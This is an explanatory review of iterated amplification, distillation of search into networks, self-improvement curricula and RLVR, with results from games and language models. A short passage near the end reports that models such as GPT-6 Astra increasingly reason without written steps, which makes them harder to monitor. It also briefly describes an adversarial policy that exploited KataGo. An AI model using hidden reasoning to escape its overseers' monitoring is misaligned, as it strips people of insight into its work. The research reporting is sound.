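All five tasks are in P, and at size 64 a simple program needs at most a few hundred steps for any of them. In permutation powering, the program can just apply the shuffle up to 63 times.

H's method isn't much worse. To find where 63 repeats take an item, H asks two questions about 31 repeats, which are broken down into questions about 15, 7, 3 and finally 1. With six possible numbers of repeats (63, 31, 15, 7, 3 and 1) and 64 possible starting items, there are at most 64 × 6 = 384 different subquestions for one shuffle. Answering a single question with the complete tree takes 63 lookups of single moves, the same number as the direct method, so filling in all 384 answers would be more work than running the tree.

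Storing answers becomes essential only when the number of repeats is enormous. For 2^100 repeats, the tree would need 2^100 lookups, while a notebook would need to hold 101 × 64 = 6,464 answers. Even then there is a shortcut, because repeating a shuffle of 64 items returns each item to its starting place within 64 repeats. One can divide 2^100 by the number of repeats an item takes to return, then follow that item for only the remainder.

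A notebook works for only one shuffle at a time, but there are about 10^89 ways to shuffle 64 items, so X would practically never see the same one twice in training. It had to learn a procedure that worked on new shuffles in a single call. This is the most impressive part of the result, although the procedure is easy.

Sequential assignments show more clearly how a tree can waste work. If c depends on a and b, and d depends on b and c, a recursive program works out b twice when it evaluates d. The waste grows quickly in long chains. At size 64, eight variables have fixed values and 56 depend on earlier ones, so working through the list in order takes 56 steps. If each of the 56 depended on the two variables just before it, a recursive program would look up fixed values about 591 billion times to evaluate the last one, for the same reason that the Fibonacci tree is so large.

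The experiment made each variable depend on two earlier ones chosen at random, instead of using chains like this. Under that rule, the tree for the last variable has only about 27 calls on average, so recovering dynamic programming is a less dramatic result than the worst case suggests.

In wildcard search, a pattern with six wildcards gives a tree with 64 leaves. No pattern occurs twice in the tree, so storing answers saves work only across questions. Each of the six positions can hold 0, 1 or a wildcard, which makes 3^6 = 729 patterns. Working out every pattern separately takes 4,096 lookups, while a table that builds larger sums from smaller ones takes 64 lookups and 665 additions.

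This tree has the same shape as the one in Saunders's search for binary strings, and it doubles with every extra wildcard. But here the context lists every input with a non-zero value, so a program can read down the list, which has at most 64 entries, and add up the values of those that match. The task would be far harder if the context gave a logical formula for the function instead. Adding up the values would then include counting the formula's solutions, which is at least as hard as any problem in NP. If a model learned to do that at steadily growing sizes, it would be evidence for the ambitious view of amplification.

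None of the 2018 tasks tests that view. Their results support the narrower claim that amplification reduces the number of labels needed, and they show that a network can replace a dynamic programming table. They don't show that amplification saves computation, since training generated up to about 130 million amplified answers to questions that a program could have answered in a few hundred steps each. The tasks also didn't involve people splitting real questions. In 2019, Evans and colleagues proposed a harder test, which would check whether learning to split high-school mathematics problems works better than supervised learning.

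### Why the easy problems matter

Both methods in 2018 started on small problems, and the lookup-table chains that Wang and colleagues studied show how much difference starting small can make. With k hidden tables of N entries each, learning from full-length chains alone takes computation exponential in k, on the order of N^Ω(k), where Ω(k) means at least some fixed multiple of k. Roughly kN log N examples nevertheless contain enough information, in principle, to identify the tables.

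Ignoring constants and logarithms, about k^4·N^6 examples are enough when the training data includes shorter chains. We can take N = 5 and, for illustration, treat the exponent in the lower bound as k itself.

| Hidden tables k | Full-length chains only (5^k) | With shorter chains (k^4 × 5^6) |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 391,000 | 64 million |
| 16 | 153 billion | 1 billion |
| 64 | 5 × 10^44 | 262 billion |

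The proof also explains how the shorter chains help. Each layer of the network learns to join two pieces that the layer below can already follow. Until the lower layer works, its output carries no information, so the layer above has nothing to learn from. When Wang and colleagues trained on all lengths at once, the layers still learned in order, from the shortest chains up. In a small experiment, a standard transformer learned chains with four hidden tables from 100,000 examples with one, two and four. One trained only on chains with four learned nothing useful.

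Training on everything at once doesn't always work. *Capability and Interpretability of Transformers on Multi-task Recurrence* (2026) describes a transformer that had to learn two rules for continuing sequences, with 10% of the input hidden. This approach failed to produce a model that handled both rules within 1,200 passes through the data. Training in stages succeeded, with the next stage starting only when accuracy passed a threshold. Iterated amplification resembles this staged training.

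Reinforcement learning has the same weakness when all the examples are hard. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026) proves this for a model that learns to walk to a goal and gets a reward only on arrival. If every starting point is far away, the training signal shrinks exponentially with the distance.

### Learning from intermediate steps

Showing the model the solution steps can remove the same obstacle. Wies, Levine and Shashua tested this on a parity problem in *Sub-Task Decomposition Enables Learning in Sequence to Sequence Tasks*. The input is a string of bits, and the answer is whether a hidden half of the positions contains an odd or even number of 1s. For 32 bits, the hidden half can be chosen in about 600 million ways, and a guess that gets most of the positions right still predicts the answer no better than chance.

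A transformer trained only on final answers had learned nothing about the 32-bit problem after more than two million training steps. It learned easily when the training data also gave the parity of each pair of hidden positions, then each group of four, and so on. The intermediate parities add only 14 labels per string.

Their theorem extends beyond parity to every problem in P, which a simple network can learn efficiently if it is given enough intermediate results. Without them, some problems in P cannot be learned in polynomial time, assuming that standard cryptography is secure. The proof turns the program for a problem into a circuit and labels the output of every gate. A problem in P needs only polynomially many gates, and therefore only polynomially many labels. A problem with no polynomial-size circuit would need too many labels to write down.

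Other theorems treat the number of examples separately from the computing needed to learn from them. *A Theory of Learning with Autoregressive Chain of Thought* (2025) considers models that solve a problem by applying the same rule many times. It shows that learning from final answers can require a number of examples proportional to the number of steps, but when the training data includes the steps, the examples needed hardly increase with the number of steps. The difference in computing is much larger. *A Theory of Online Learning with Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) considers rules that compare a weighted sum with a threshold. Under a standard hardness assumption, no polynomial-time algorithm can learn repeated use of such a rule from final answers alone, but one can if it sees the steps.

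Iterated amplification is somewhere between these two kinds of training. X doesn't train on the subanswers together with the question they helped to answer, but it trains on the subquestions separately, so it gets the intermediate results one level at a time. This may be enough when the subquestions are natural smaller versions of the whole problem, as they are for shuffles, but it is less clear that it would be enough for a circuit with thousands of unrelated gates.

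*On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* (2026) proves that a transformer that can already carry out single steps learns to chain a few of them when only the final answer is rewarded. Past a critical chain length, correct answers become so rare that training makes almost no progress, and the model must be shown the intermediate steps.

### Models that label their own harder problems

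*Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges* (Lee, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2025) tests small transformers that generate their own training answers, whereas in most of this theory someone supplies the correct ones. Each model had 14 million parameters and began with correct answers to easy problems. It then answered slightly harder problems, trained on its answers, and repeated the process.

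For addition with the digits written in reverse order, the model started with 2 million correct examples of up to 16 digits. Each round added 50,000 examples one digit longer, using the model's own answers. It eventually added 100-digit numbers almost perfectly. The same method extended copying from 10 characters to more than 120.

This procedure relies on easy-to-hard generalisation and doesn't split questions. A model trained on 16-digit sums usually gets 17-digit sums right as well. When it gets too many wrong, the errors enter the training data and make the next round worse, until accuracy collapses. Lee and colleagues call this an error avalanche. It happened after a few rounds of addition with the digits in the usual order.

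They prevented it with two filters that need no correct answers. Wrong answers were often too short, so one filter removed answers much shorter than the longest in the batch. This extended ordinary addition from 10 digits to about 70 with over 98% accuracy. For the other filter, they trained several models from different random starting points and kept only the answers that most of the models agreed on.

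Multiplication needed both filters. The models started with problems of up to 5 × 5 digits, written out with intermediate steps. Without filtering, accuracy on 6 × 6 digits reached only 13.7% after seven rounds. On 5 × 6 digits, single models got 31% right on average, but when at least four out of five agreed, their shared answer was right 93.3% of the time. With both filters, the models could solve 9 × 9 digit problems almost perfectly by round 31. Voting also let models that started with maze paths of 9 steps find paths of 30 steps. It worked about as well as a program that checked the paths.

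In this setting, voting is the closest thing to amplification, because it uses several calls to get a better answer than one call would give. Lee and colleagues found that a model tended to memorise the wrong answers in its own training data, and that later rounds made it less likely to correct them. But after 20 rounds, a model could still learn the next length from data with a surprising number of wrong examples.

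Progress also sped up, because models that had mastered longer problems could go further beyond them. Lee and colleagues could therefore add several lengths per round instead of one, which cut the rounds needed to reach 10 × 10 multiplication from 41 to 19. They chose the new lengths by checking accuracy against correct answers, which a developer wouldn't have for an unsolved problem. In *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization* (2025), a model doubled the problem length each round, from 5 steps to 10, 20 and 40, and the final model was nearly perfect on problems of up to 160 steps.

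The problem lengths grow exponentially from round to round, but the work needed to solve a problem grows only in proportion to its length. Adding two 100-digit numbers takes about 100 small steps, and following a chain of 160 steps takes 160. A model that masters these problems in a few rounds has learned an efficient algorithm quickly, but this isn't an exponential speedup because the model hasn't avoided an exponentially large search.

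Zhang and Parkes came closer to the original method in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning is a Policy Improvement Operator* (2023). Their model first solved addition problems by reasoning step by step, which let it handle problems it couldn't answer directly. They then trained it to give the same answers without the steps. The reasoning serves as amplification, like search in AlphaZero, and the training serves as distillation. According to Lee and colleagues, this extended the model's addition from 6 digits to 24.

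### Answers built from smaller answers

The closest successor to the 2018 experiments is *Compositional Self-Improvement* (November 2026). Shin, Chen and colleagues trained transformers about the size of Lee's on answers that a fixed rule assembled from the model's own answers to smaller problems. In one task, the model finds a route through a grid of connected rooms. It starts with single rooms, and the rule joins its routes through neighbouring rooms into a training answer for a larger grid. After 12 rounds, the grids have up to 13 rooms.

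With the same schedule, models that trained on their own direct answers made little or no progress on grids or addition. Models that trained on assembled answers did much better, as long as they were reliable to begin with. A model that initially solved 99.4% of single rooms reached an average of 80.9% on grids of 2 to 13 rooms, while one that started at 79.9% reached only 19.4%. This gap is plausible because, if errors are independent, the stronger model would get 13 single-room routes all correct about 92% of the time, and the weaker one about 5%.

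Shin and colleagues prove that assembled answers are more accurate than direct ones whenever the model's error rate on the whole problem is higher than the chance that at least one smaller answer is wrong plus the chance that the rule gives a wrong result from correct smaller answers. The errors don't have to be independent.

The rule used for addition is faulty. It splits long numbers into blocks, adds each block separately and writes the results side by side, so the total is wrong whenever a digit has to carry from one block to the next. With those wrong totals in the training data, accuracy rose at first and then fell. When the researchers filtered them out, the model kept improving up to 23 digits. It also solved sums with a carry between blocks, although the filter had removed every such example, perhaps because the model had learned about carrying from the digits inside each block.

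Filtering didn't work as well for finding the longest run of a repeated symbol. Joining 01111 and 11200 makes a run of six 1s, but the rule only compares the longest run in each half, so it gives an answer of four. A filter can remove such mistakes, but that leaves no training examples with long runs across a join. With or without the filter, accuracy fell almost to zero when a run across the join was three symbols longer than any run in either half.

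A better decomposition would fix this. H could also ask for the lengths of the runs at the two ends of each half, but X would then have to learn to answer those questions too. A decomposition that works for most questions isn't enough, because the model may never learn the cases the decomposition misses, even if every answer in its training data is correct.

Assembled answers can be useful even when many are wrong. In another test, a six-layer transformer had to apply five operations in a row to a string. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model never produced a correct answer, so it never earned a reward. After brief training on assembled answers, only 77% of which were correct, it got enough answers right for reinforcement learning to improve it steadily.

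### How far the savings in training can go

The strongest theorems in this area concern how much help a model needs to learn. *Learning to Reason with Curriculum I* (Rajaraman, Huang and colleagues, 2026) proves that a model can learn from exponentially fewer worked solutions if it requests them only for problems that are currently hard for it. In the sequel, *Learning to Reason with Curriculum II* (2026), the model also creates easier problems by splitting long ones into pieces.

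The sequel considers a machine that changes its state by applying the same unknown rule T times. The learner has to predict the final state, and it can request a label that gives the state at any step. Labelling a whole run takes T labels. The new method learns to predict short stretches, joins them into longer ones, and uses labels only at selected points. The number of labels then grows roughly as 2^√(log T), slower than any fixed power of T. For a million steps this expression is about 22, though the theorem's bound omits constants and other factors.

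A second result covers a model trained with a program that checks its final answers. If the model gets each short stretch of a solution right half the time, it will get 20 stretches in a row right only about once in a million attempts, so rewarding complete solutions would be hopeless. Rajaraman and colleagues show that the model needs to do well only on the short stretches, because training can build up from there.

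Here repeated splitting and joining provably gives an exponential reduction in how good the starting model has to be. But the task is still in P, since anyone who knows the rule can run it for T steps. The proof requires each state to contain everything that matters for the next step. A running total has this property, but a half-finished transit plan probably doesn't, unless the state includes the whole plan.

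*Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (2026) proves that no training algorithm can guarantee, for transformers in general, that what they learn on short problems will carry over to long ones. It also proves that even for one restricted class, such a guarantee requires exponentially long training strings. In practice, transformers have gone from lengths of 50 to 150, or from 40 to 500, before their accuracy fell. Iterated amplification requires less generalization, because every round provides training questions of the new size. X only has to be reliable one level below the questions H is splitting, but this must hold at every level.

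## How much search a trained network can absorb

If X has to stay reliable at every level, it matters how much of the amplified system's work each distillation preserves. Game programs give the clearest measurements, because the same network can play with or without search. The difference in playing strength shows how much of the search the network has not absorbed.

### Games with the search switched off

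The best-known figures are for AlphaGo Zero. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) describes a version that trained for about 40 days on 29 million games against itself. With five seconds of search per move, it reached an Elo rating of 5,185. The network alone, always playing the move it gave the highest probability, reached 3,055. A player with a 200-point Elo advantage should win about 75% of games. At a gap of 2,130 points, the network alone would beat the full program less than once in 100,000 games.

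Part of this gap comes from the size of the search. The program's training searches took 1,600 steps, but it could run perhaps 10,000 in five seconds, so the network was trained on smaller searches than the one it is compared with here. Even so, the network without search is much weaker than a program searching for 1,600 steps. An earlier, smaller version of AlphaGo Zero, using searches of that size, overtook AlphaGo Lee, the program that beat the champion Lee Sedol, after 36 hours of training. AlphaGo Lee is rated 3,739, and after 40 days of training the larger network without search was still almost 700 points below it.

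The network had still absorbed a great deal, since it began with random moves. Without search, it should win nearly four in ten games against AlphaGo Fan, which has a rating of 3,144 and beat the European champion in 2015 using search and 176 graphics processors. The gap between a network and its own search can stay wide while both improve, because a better network also makes the search better.

In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024), Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues tried to distil a chess search in one go. They had the chess program Stockfish spend 50 milliseconds scoring each legal move in every position from 10 million human games on the website Lichess. They then trained transformers with up to 270 million parameters on the resulting 15.3 billion scores. The largest reached a blitz rating of 2,895 against people on Lichess, which is grandmaster level. It can't have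 done this by memorising positions, because almost every new game soon reaches positions that aren't in the training data.

They also held a tournament between programs, with ratings on a separate scale. AlphaZero and Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program that uses AlphaZero's method, each played both with a 400-step search and with its network alone.

| Program | Network picks a move in one call | Network rates every legal move | With search |
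|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 1,777 | 1,992 | 2,470 |
| Leela Chess Zero | 2,292 | 2,418 | 2,858 |
| 270-million-parameter transformer | – | 2,299 | 2,711 (Stockfish, its teacher) |

Evaluating every legal move takes about 30 network calls in a typical position, so only the ratings for one call per move measure how much of the search's strength the network keeps in a single quick answer. Playing without search, on one call per move, lowers AlphaZero's rating by 693 points and Leela's by 566.

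Leela's network has absorbed much more search than AlphaZero's. With one call per move, it should score about 26% against AlphaZero with its full 400-step search, while AlphaZero's own network should score about 2%. But Leela still gains almost as much from searching as AlphaZero does. Ruoss and colleagues warn that the programs differ in their training and in how much of the game's history they receive, so the comparison is only rough.

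The gains from size shrank as the researchers' transformers grew. Going from 9 million to 136 million parameters added 234 Elo points, and doubling the size from there added 40, which left the largest model 412 points behind Stockfish. The researchers concluded that closing the gap might take a different design or better training rather than a larger network.

Better training helped. *Stop Regressing* (2024) found that encoding Stockfish's scores differently let a transformer of the same size match AlphaZero's 400-step search on chess puzzles. Ruoss and colleagues also used this encoding, and their largest model solved 95.4% of puzzles, compared with AlphaZero's 95.6%. But it was 171 Elo points weaker than AlphaZero in full games, probably because a game takes dozens of moves and one bad move can lose it.

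Stockfish's scores for the training data also took the equivalent of 8,864 days of computing on one machine. To save that much computing, the network would have to replace Stockfish's searches in about 530 million more positions, not counting the computing needed to train and run the network. Amortisation on this scale saves computing overall only for a task that comes up very often.

Sometimes a network can replace a search of almost any depth. In chess, a fortress is a position in which the weaker side can hold out indefinitely. A program that looks a fixed number of moves ahead may never detect this, because the stronger side keeps its extra pieces however far the search goes. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024) gives an example in which a network from the Leela project correctly evaluated a fortress as a draw and found the only move that held it. The network could do this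 because fortresses have recognisable features. Positions without such features still require search.

The strongest chess programs still use search. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) lists April 2026 ratings of 3,652 for Stockfish and 3,444 for Leela. Stockfish now uses a small neural network to evaluate positions, but its main algorithm is still classical search.

### Strong play and exact solutions

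All these ratings come from positions that arise in ordinary games. A solution to chess would also have to give the right result in positions that no sensible player would reach. *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (2025) describes a transformer that learned from Stockfish's moves and was then tested on unfamiliar positions. It reliably chose legal moves, and often good ones. But in Chess960, a variant that shuffles the pieces' starting positions, it was weaker than programs that search.

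Even a network with search can have large blind spots. KataGo, a leading open-source Go program, plays far better than any human. In 2022, a team including Tony Wang and Adam Gleave trained an opponent to beat it, and the opponent won more than 97% of its games against KataGo running at superhuman settings. It won by leading KataGo into building large circular groups of stones that KataGo wrongly treated as safe, rather than by playing good Go. Human experts learned the trick and beat KataGo without a computer's help.

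For most players, a program with this weakness is as useful as one without it. A similar weakness may matter more in iterated amplification, because splitting a question can produce subquestions that nobody would normally ask. If X has trained mainly on typical questions, its accuracy on those is weak evidence of its accuracy on these subquestions.

### Answers without written steps

Tree search like AlphaGo's doesn't carry over easily to language models. Eric Jang, a former Google robotics researcher who has been rebuilding AlphaGo, discussed the reasons in a 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. One difference is that a language model picks each fragment of a word from tens of thousands of options or more, far more than a Go player has moves, and many of those choices don't affect the argument. Language models mostly improve their answers by writing out their reasoning instead,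 so making them answer immediately is the equivalent of switching off AlphaGo's search.

A model can learn to do without written steps if training removes them gradually. In 2024, Yuntian Deng, Yejin Choi and Stuart Shieber trained GPT-2 Small, a 2019 language model, to multiply by writing out its working. They then removed the working a little at a time, training the model further after each cut, until it wrote only the answer. The resulting model could multiply two nine-digit numbers with up to 99% accuracy. The same model couldn't get beyond four-digit numbers when it trained only on questions and answers.

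This is a large improvement, but the work needed for multiplication grows slowly with the number of digits. Long multiplication takes 16 single-digit products for two four-digit numbers and 81 for two nine-digit numbers. The model could also spread the work over more than one call, because it writes the answer, which has up to 18 digits, one digit at a time.

Ping Yu and colleagues at Meta, also in 2024, tested a wider range of methods that make a language model do extra work before answering. One has the model rephrase the question, and another has it remove irrelevant material. A third, which is a small case of amplification, splits the job of judging an answer into separate criteria and merges the verdicts. The researchers trained a model to give the resulting answers directly, and it kept most or all of the benefit. But the same training failed for step-by-step reasoning on school mathematics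 problems, where the model's direct answers remained far worse than its reasoned ones.

Newer models can do many such problems without any special distillation. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon*, a post from September 2026, reports tests in which OpenAI's models had to give the final answer immediately. On GSM1k, a set of school mathematics problems, GPT-5.5 got 84% right and GPT-6 Astra got 97%.

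The tests covered 37 sets of tasks, and Astra's results varied enormously between them.

| Task, with no written steps | GPT-5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Following a chain of lookups, up to ten | 63% | 100% |
| Competition mathematics | 39% | 77% |
| Chess puzzles | 34% | 78% |
| Sudoku | 25% | 31% |
| Computing a hash | 4% | 20% |
| KenKen (a number puzzle with arithmetic clues) | 3% | 15% |

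Like the chains of lookup tables that Wang, Nichani and colleagues studied, these lookups are easy to compress into a few layers. Sudoku and KenKen often require trying a number, seeing what follows and going back if it leads to a contradiction. Astra did poorly on both, and on sudoku it was barely better than its predecessor. These two tasks most resemble the searches in the ambitious view of amplification.

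The post summarises the results as a time horizon, the length of task (in human working time) that a model gets right half the time. Its estimate for Astra is between 8 minutes and an hour, probably 15 to 40 minutes, compared with 3 minutes for GPT-5.5. The estimate depends heavily on the assumption that Astra would get every task wrong in ten imaginary sets of tasks lasting 2 to 96 hours. The researchers added these sets because Astra scored at least 98% on ten of the real ones, and the suite had too few long tasks to show where it would fail. Without the imaginary sets, the short-answer tasks give a horizon of two and a half hours. If the researchers instead leave out the sets that Astra had nearly mastered, the horizon is about nine minutes.

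A tree of subquestions needs much higher accuracy than that. Astra's horizon at 80% accuracy is only about a minute and a half with the imaginary tasks included.

In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found a similar jump. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) that Astra, without written working, solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The previous best among the models AISI had tested was about 6 minutes.

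Much of this ability seems to come from general training rather than from distilling particular searches. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that models reason better without written steps when they have lower perplexity after pretraining, meaning they predict text better. Some changes to a network's design also help. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, by the LessWrong user draganover (2026), gives more evidence for the link with perplexity.

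A change of design may also hide extra work inside a call. As draganover notes, Astra is reportedly a looped transformer, which sends its data through the same layers several times. Looping allows more steps in sequence and so avoids some of the limits on networks of fixed depth, but each pass takes computing time. Extra text can have a similar effect even if it contains no reasoning. In the September tests, adding the numbers from 1 to 500 to each competition mathematics question raised Astra's accuracy by about 12 percentage points, because the numbers gave the model more places to compute. Some of the work that used to be written out therefore now happens inside the model, where it still takes computation.

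Human working time is also a poor measure of search. A student who takes one small step every second gets through 2,400 steps in 40 minutes, so a model that gives the same answer at once has replaced a few thousand steps, far fewer than the billions of leaves in a large search tree. It may have replaced fewer still, because it may recognise a standard result that the student had to derive. These tests are good evidence that a network can absorb longer and longer lines of reasoning, but they don't measure whether it can absorb a search in which every extra step doubles the number of possibilities.

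### The price of a deeper search

The board game Hex allows a more direct test, because the board can be any size. Players take turns placing pieces, and the first to connect their two sides of the board wins. In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) trained about 200 networks with AlphaZero's method on boards from 3×3 to 9×9, then measured how well they played with searches of different sizes.

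On the 9×9 board, ten times as much training made up for about fifteen times less search, until only a single step of search remained. The two factors are close, though Jones had expected search to need much less compute than training for the same improvement, since a search has to find a good move in only one position while training has to improve play in all of them.

At this rate, absorbing the largest search Jones tested, which had 512 steps, takes about 200 times as much training. A search S times larger takes about S^0.85 times as much. If three moves are worth considering at each turn, looking one move further ahead triples the search and multiplies the training needed to absorb it by about 2.5. Looking ten moves further ahead would multiply the search by 59,000 and the training by about 11,000. That is well beyond the range Jones measured, but if the same relationship held, the training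 would still grow exponentially with depth.

The network can take over more of the search as developers train it further, but the training compute required grows almost as fast as the amount of search it replaces. The extra training is worthwhile only because it is done once and the trained network can be used many times. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) notes that other researchers found similar returns to training in Connect Four and Pentago, so the pattern isn't peculiar to Hex.

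Jones's results across board sizes are more favourable to amplification. The minimum computation needed to train a network to perfect play rose about sevenfold each time the side of the board grew by one, or about 118,000-fold from 3×3 to 9×9. Over the same range, the number of ways to arrange black pieces, white pieces and empty cells on the board rises from about 20,000 to 4 × 10^38. The computation needed for training therefore grew far more slowly than the computation needed to search every arrangement would.

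This figure includes the computing used in every round of search and imitation, so it is the nearest thing to a measurement of the whole loop. The computing needed grows roughly sevenfold with each unit added to the board's side. A board with n cells has a side of √n, so the total grows roughly as 7^√n, which is much slower than exponential growth in n but faster than any polynomial. At that rate, a 19×19 board would take about 280 million times as much computing as a 9×9 one.

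Jones found that a constant factor per step in board size fitted well, and that results on small boards accurately predicted those on larger ones. Jones tested only seven board sizes, and a polynomial such as n^5.3 would rise by the same total factor, but it would rise about 21-fold from 3×3 to 4×4 and only 3.5-fold from 8×8 to 9×9. Jones also looked for sudden jumps in performance, which might have meant that a network had found a key insight, and saw none.

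"Perfect play" also has a limited meaning here. In games that began from an empty board, the best networks, using a 64-step search, matched MoHex, a conventional program that plays perfectly on boards up to 9×9. The networks only had to handle the positions that their own play led to, and nobody tested whether they were right about every other position.

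## Whether repeated self-training extends what language models can solve

AI companies improve language models mainly by reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check, rather than by amplifying the models' own reasoning. Wei Dai, who had questioned Christiano about creative insight in 2018, more recently asked what to conclude from this. Dai's impression was that language models, even after training on nearly everything people have written, reason too poorly for iterated amplification to make them arbitrarily capable.

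Dai suggested three possible explanations. Language models may have a defect in their design or training. Human reasoning may be defective, in which case HCH would never have worked either. Or the limit may lie in reasoning itself, so that no reasoner can reach arbitrary levels just by consulting more copies of itself.

One commenter suspected that language models have a fixable defect, but saw a deeper problem for HCH, which is that reasoning can't replace missing evidence. A tree of a billion people can't predict the weather far ahead from a limited set of measurements, because small measurement errors grow until the forecast is useless. Even when thinking would eventually give the answer, it often takes much less effort to go and look. The objection applies to Christiano's example of salt and sugar, since splitting the question doesn't help unless somebody in the tree knows the solubilities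 or can measure them, but not to the search for a binary string, where the problem itself contains everything needed.

The same commenter thought that companies were already using part of the amplification loop, because their models work something out slowly and then train to do it faster. Another replied that in a very large search this works only if the model starts with a good sense of which paths are promising. The many checkable examples in mathematics and programming could give it that sense up to the human range and somewhat beyond, but not indefinitely.

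### Learning from checked answers

The companies' method is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). In a typical set-up, the model writes eight solutions to a problem, each with its reasoning. A program compares the final answers with the correct one, or runs the model's code against tests. Training makes successful attempts more likely and failed ones less likely, and the updated model then writes the next batch.

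Eight attempts and a checker do better than one attempt. If each attempt succeeds 20% of the time, at least one of the eight succeeds 83% of the time. Making several attempts and checking them resembles amplification, and training the model to succeed at the first attempt resembles distillation.

But in iterated amplification, the training signal comes from how H splits questions and combines answers, whereas in RLVR it comes from an external checker. The checker keeps most wrong answers from being reinforced, and running code can reveal facts that the model couldn't have worked out. Relying on a checker limits RLVR to tasks with checkable answers, while Christiano designed amplification for tasks without them. RLVR also usually trains the model to write out good reasoning rather than to do without it, so the finished model may still need a long chain of reasoning for every answer.

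Like the reinforcement learning on small algorithmic tasks, RLVR may need to start with easier problems, because it rarely finds a first success on hard ones. If a model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts, a batch of eight attempts contains a success less than 1% of the time.

### Counting what a model can solve

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* whether RLVR adds new abilities or only makes models more reliable at what they could already do. They compared models before and after training using pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, its chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)^k.

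Suppose a test has two problems, and training makes the model much better at one but unable to solve the other.

| | Success rate on problem A | Success rate on problem B | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10% | 1% | 5.5% | 96% |
| After training | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |

With one attempt per problem, the trained model is about eight times better than the original. But with 256 attempts, the original model almost always solves both problems, while the trained model solves only one.

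Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and questions about images, in models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. In one experiment, 450 training steps raised the pass@1 of Qwen2.5-7B on new competition mathematics problems from 10.2% to 28.3% but lowered its pass@256 from 69.1% to 63.9%. Of the 30 problems in the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, the original model solved 23 at least once, while a trained version solved 19 of those 23 and no others.

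A model can also guess the right answer. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one about 64% of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind the original model's rarest successes. After removing problems that were easy to guess, they found valid reasoning for five of the six hardest solved problems that they could clearly judge. Programming results showed the same pattern, and guessing is a less likely explanation for them because it rarely produces code that passes every test.

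Yue and colleagues concluded that RLVR doesn't create new reasoning abilities and that the original model's abilities set an upper limit on what the trained model can solve. Some readers took this as bad news for iterated amplification, since a loop that only makes existing successes more frequent would soon have nothing left to amplify. The results for distillation in the same experiments were more hopeful. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on the written reasoning of a much stronger model, DeepSeek-R1, beat its original version at every number of attempts tested. However, the teacher was a separate model, whereas iterated amplification uses copies of the student.

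Making rare successes common can also save a lot of compute. If the original model solves a problem once in a million attempts, training it to solve the problem reliably cuts the attempts needed for each solution by a factor of a million. A model's success rate can fall exponentially as solutions get longer, so training would give an exponential speedup if it made solutions of every length reliable using compute that grew only polynomially with length. The successes that Yue and colleagues counted took at most about a thousand attempts, so on those problems RLVR can't have been more than about a thousand times faster than repeated sampling with a checker.

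### Gains that the average hides

A model's pass@256 can fall even as it learns to solve new problems, if it loses the ability to solve a larger number of others. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (Chen, Zheng et al., 2026) tracked individual problems while training Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Some problems that the original model had failed in all 256 attempts became solvable early in training, but a larger number that it had been able to solve became unsolvable.

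They blame the losses on continued practice with problems the model can already solve. If one attempt in eight succeeds, the chance of at least one success in 256 is almost 100%, so more practice on that problem can't raise pass@256, but it can narrow the range of approaches the model tries. On two difficult sets of problems, training from the 5th to the 20th pass through the data raised pass@1 only from 37.3% to 37.7%, but lowered pass@256 from 75.2% to 70.6%.

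When the researchers updated the model only on problems where all eight attempts had failed, its pass@256 on difficult tests rose above the original model's. Such an update has no successes to copy, so it can only make the failed approaches less likely. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) likewise finds that problems a model solves only occasionally are the most at risk, and proposes keeping the model close to its original behaviour on them.

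What the model learned before RLVR also matters. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026), reinforcement learning mostly improved reliability in models that had already trained on correct solutions to the same questions. When it started directly from a partly pretrained model, it improved both pass@1 and pass@32. The proposed explanation is that a model that hasn't seen the solutions has to find its own.

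Liu and colleagues at Nvidia argued in *ProRL* (2025) that longer reinforcement learning could enable a model to solve problems that the starting model failed no matter how many times it tried. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) reports gains in both pass@1 and pass@256 for Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek models, but a teacher guided the models on problems near or beyond their limit. Those gains can't all count as self-improvement, because some of the new reasoning came from the teacher.

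*RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) supports Yue's side. It concludes that RLVR changes which outputs a model produces, but not how the model internally represents errors in arithmetic. This evidence is about arithmetic, not about whether a model can learn to combine its skills in new ways.

### Putting old skills together

Tasks that the model can't have seen before give a cleaner test. In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) wrote 25 string operations, such as removing the vowels or reversing the word order, and gave them meaningless names like "func_16". They taught Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct what each operation does, then hid the definitions and trained it with reinforcement learning on problems that applied two operations in a row. They tested it on operations that had not appeared in the reinforcement learning stage.

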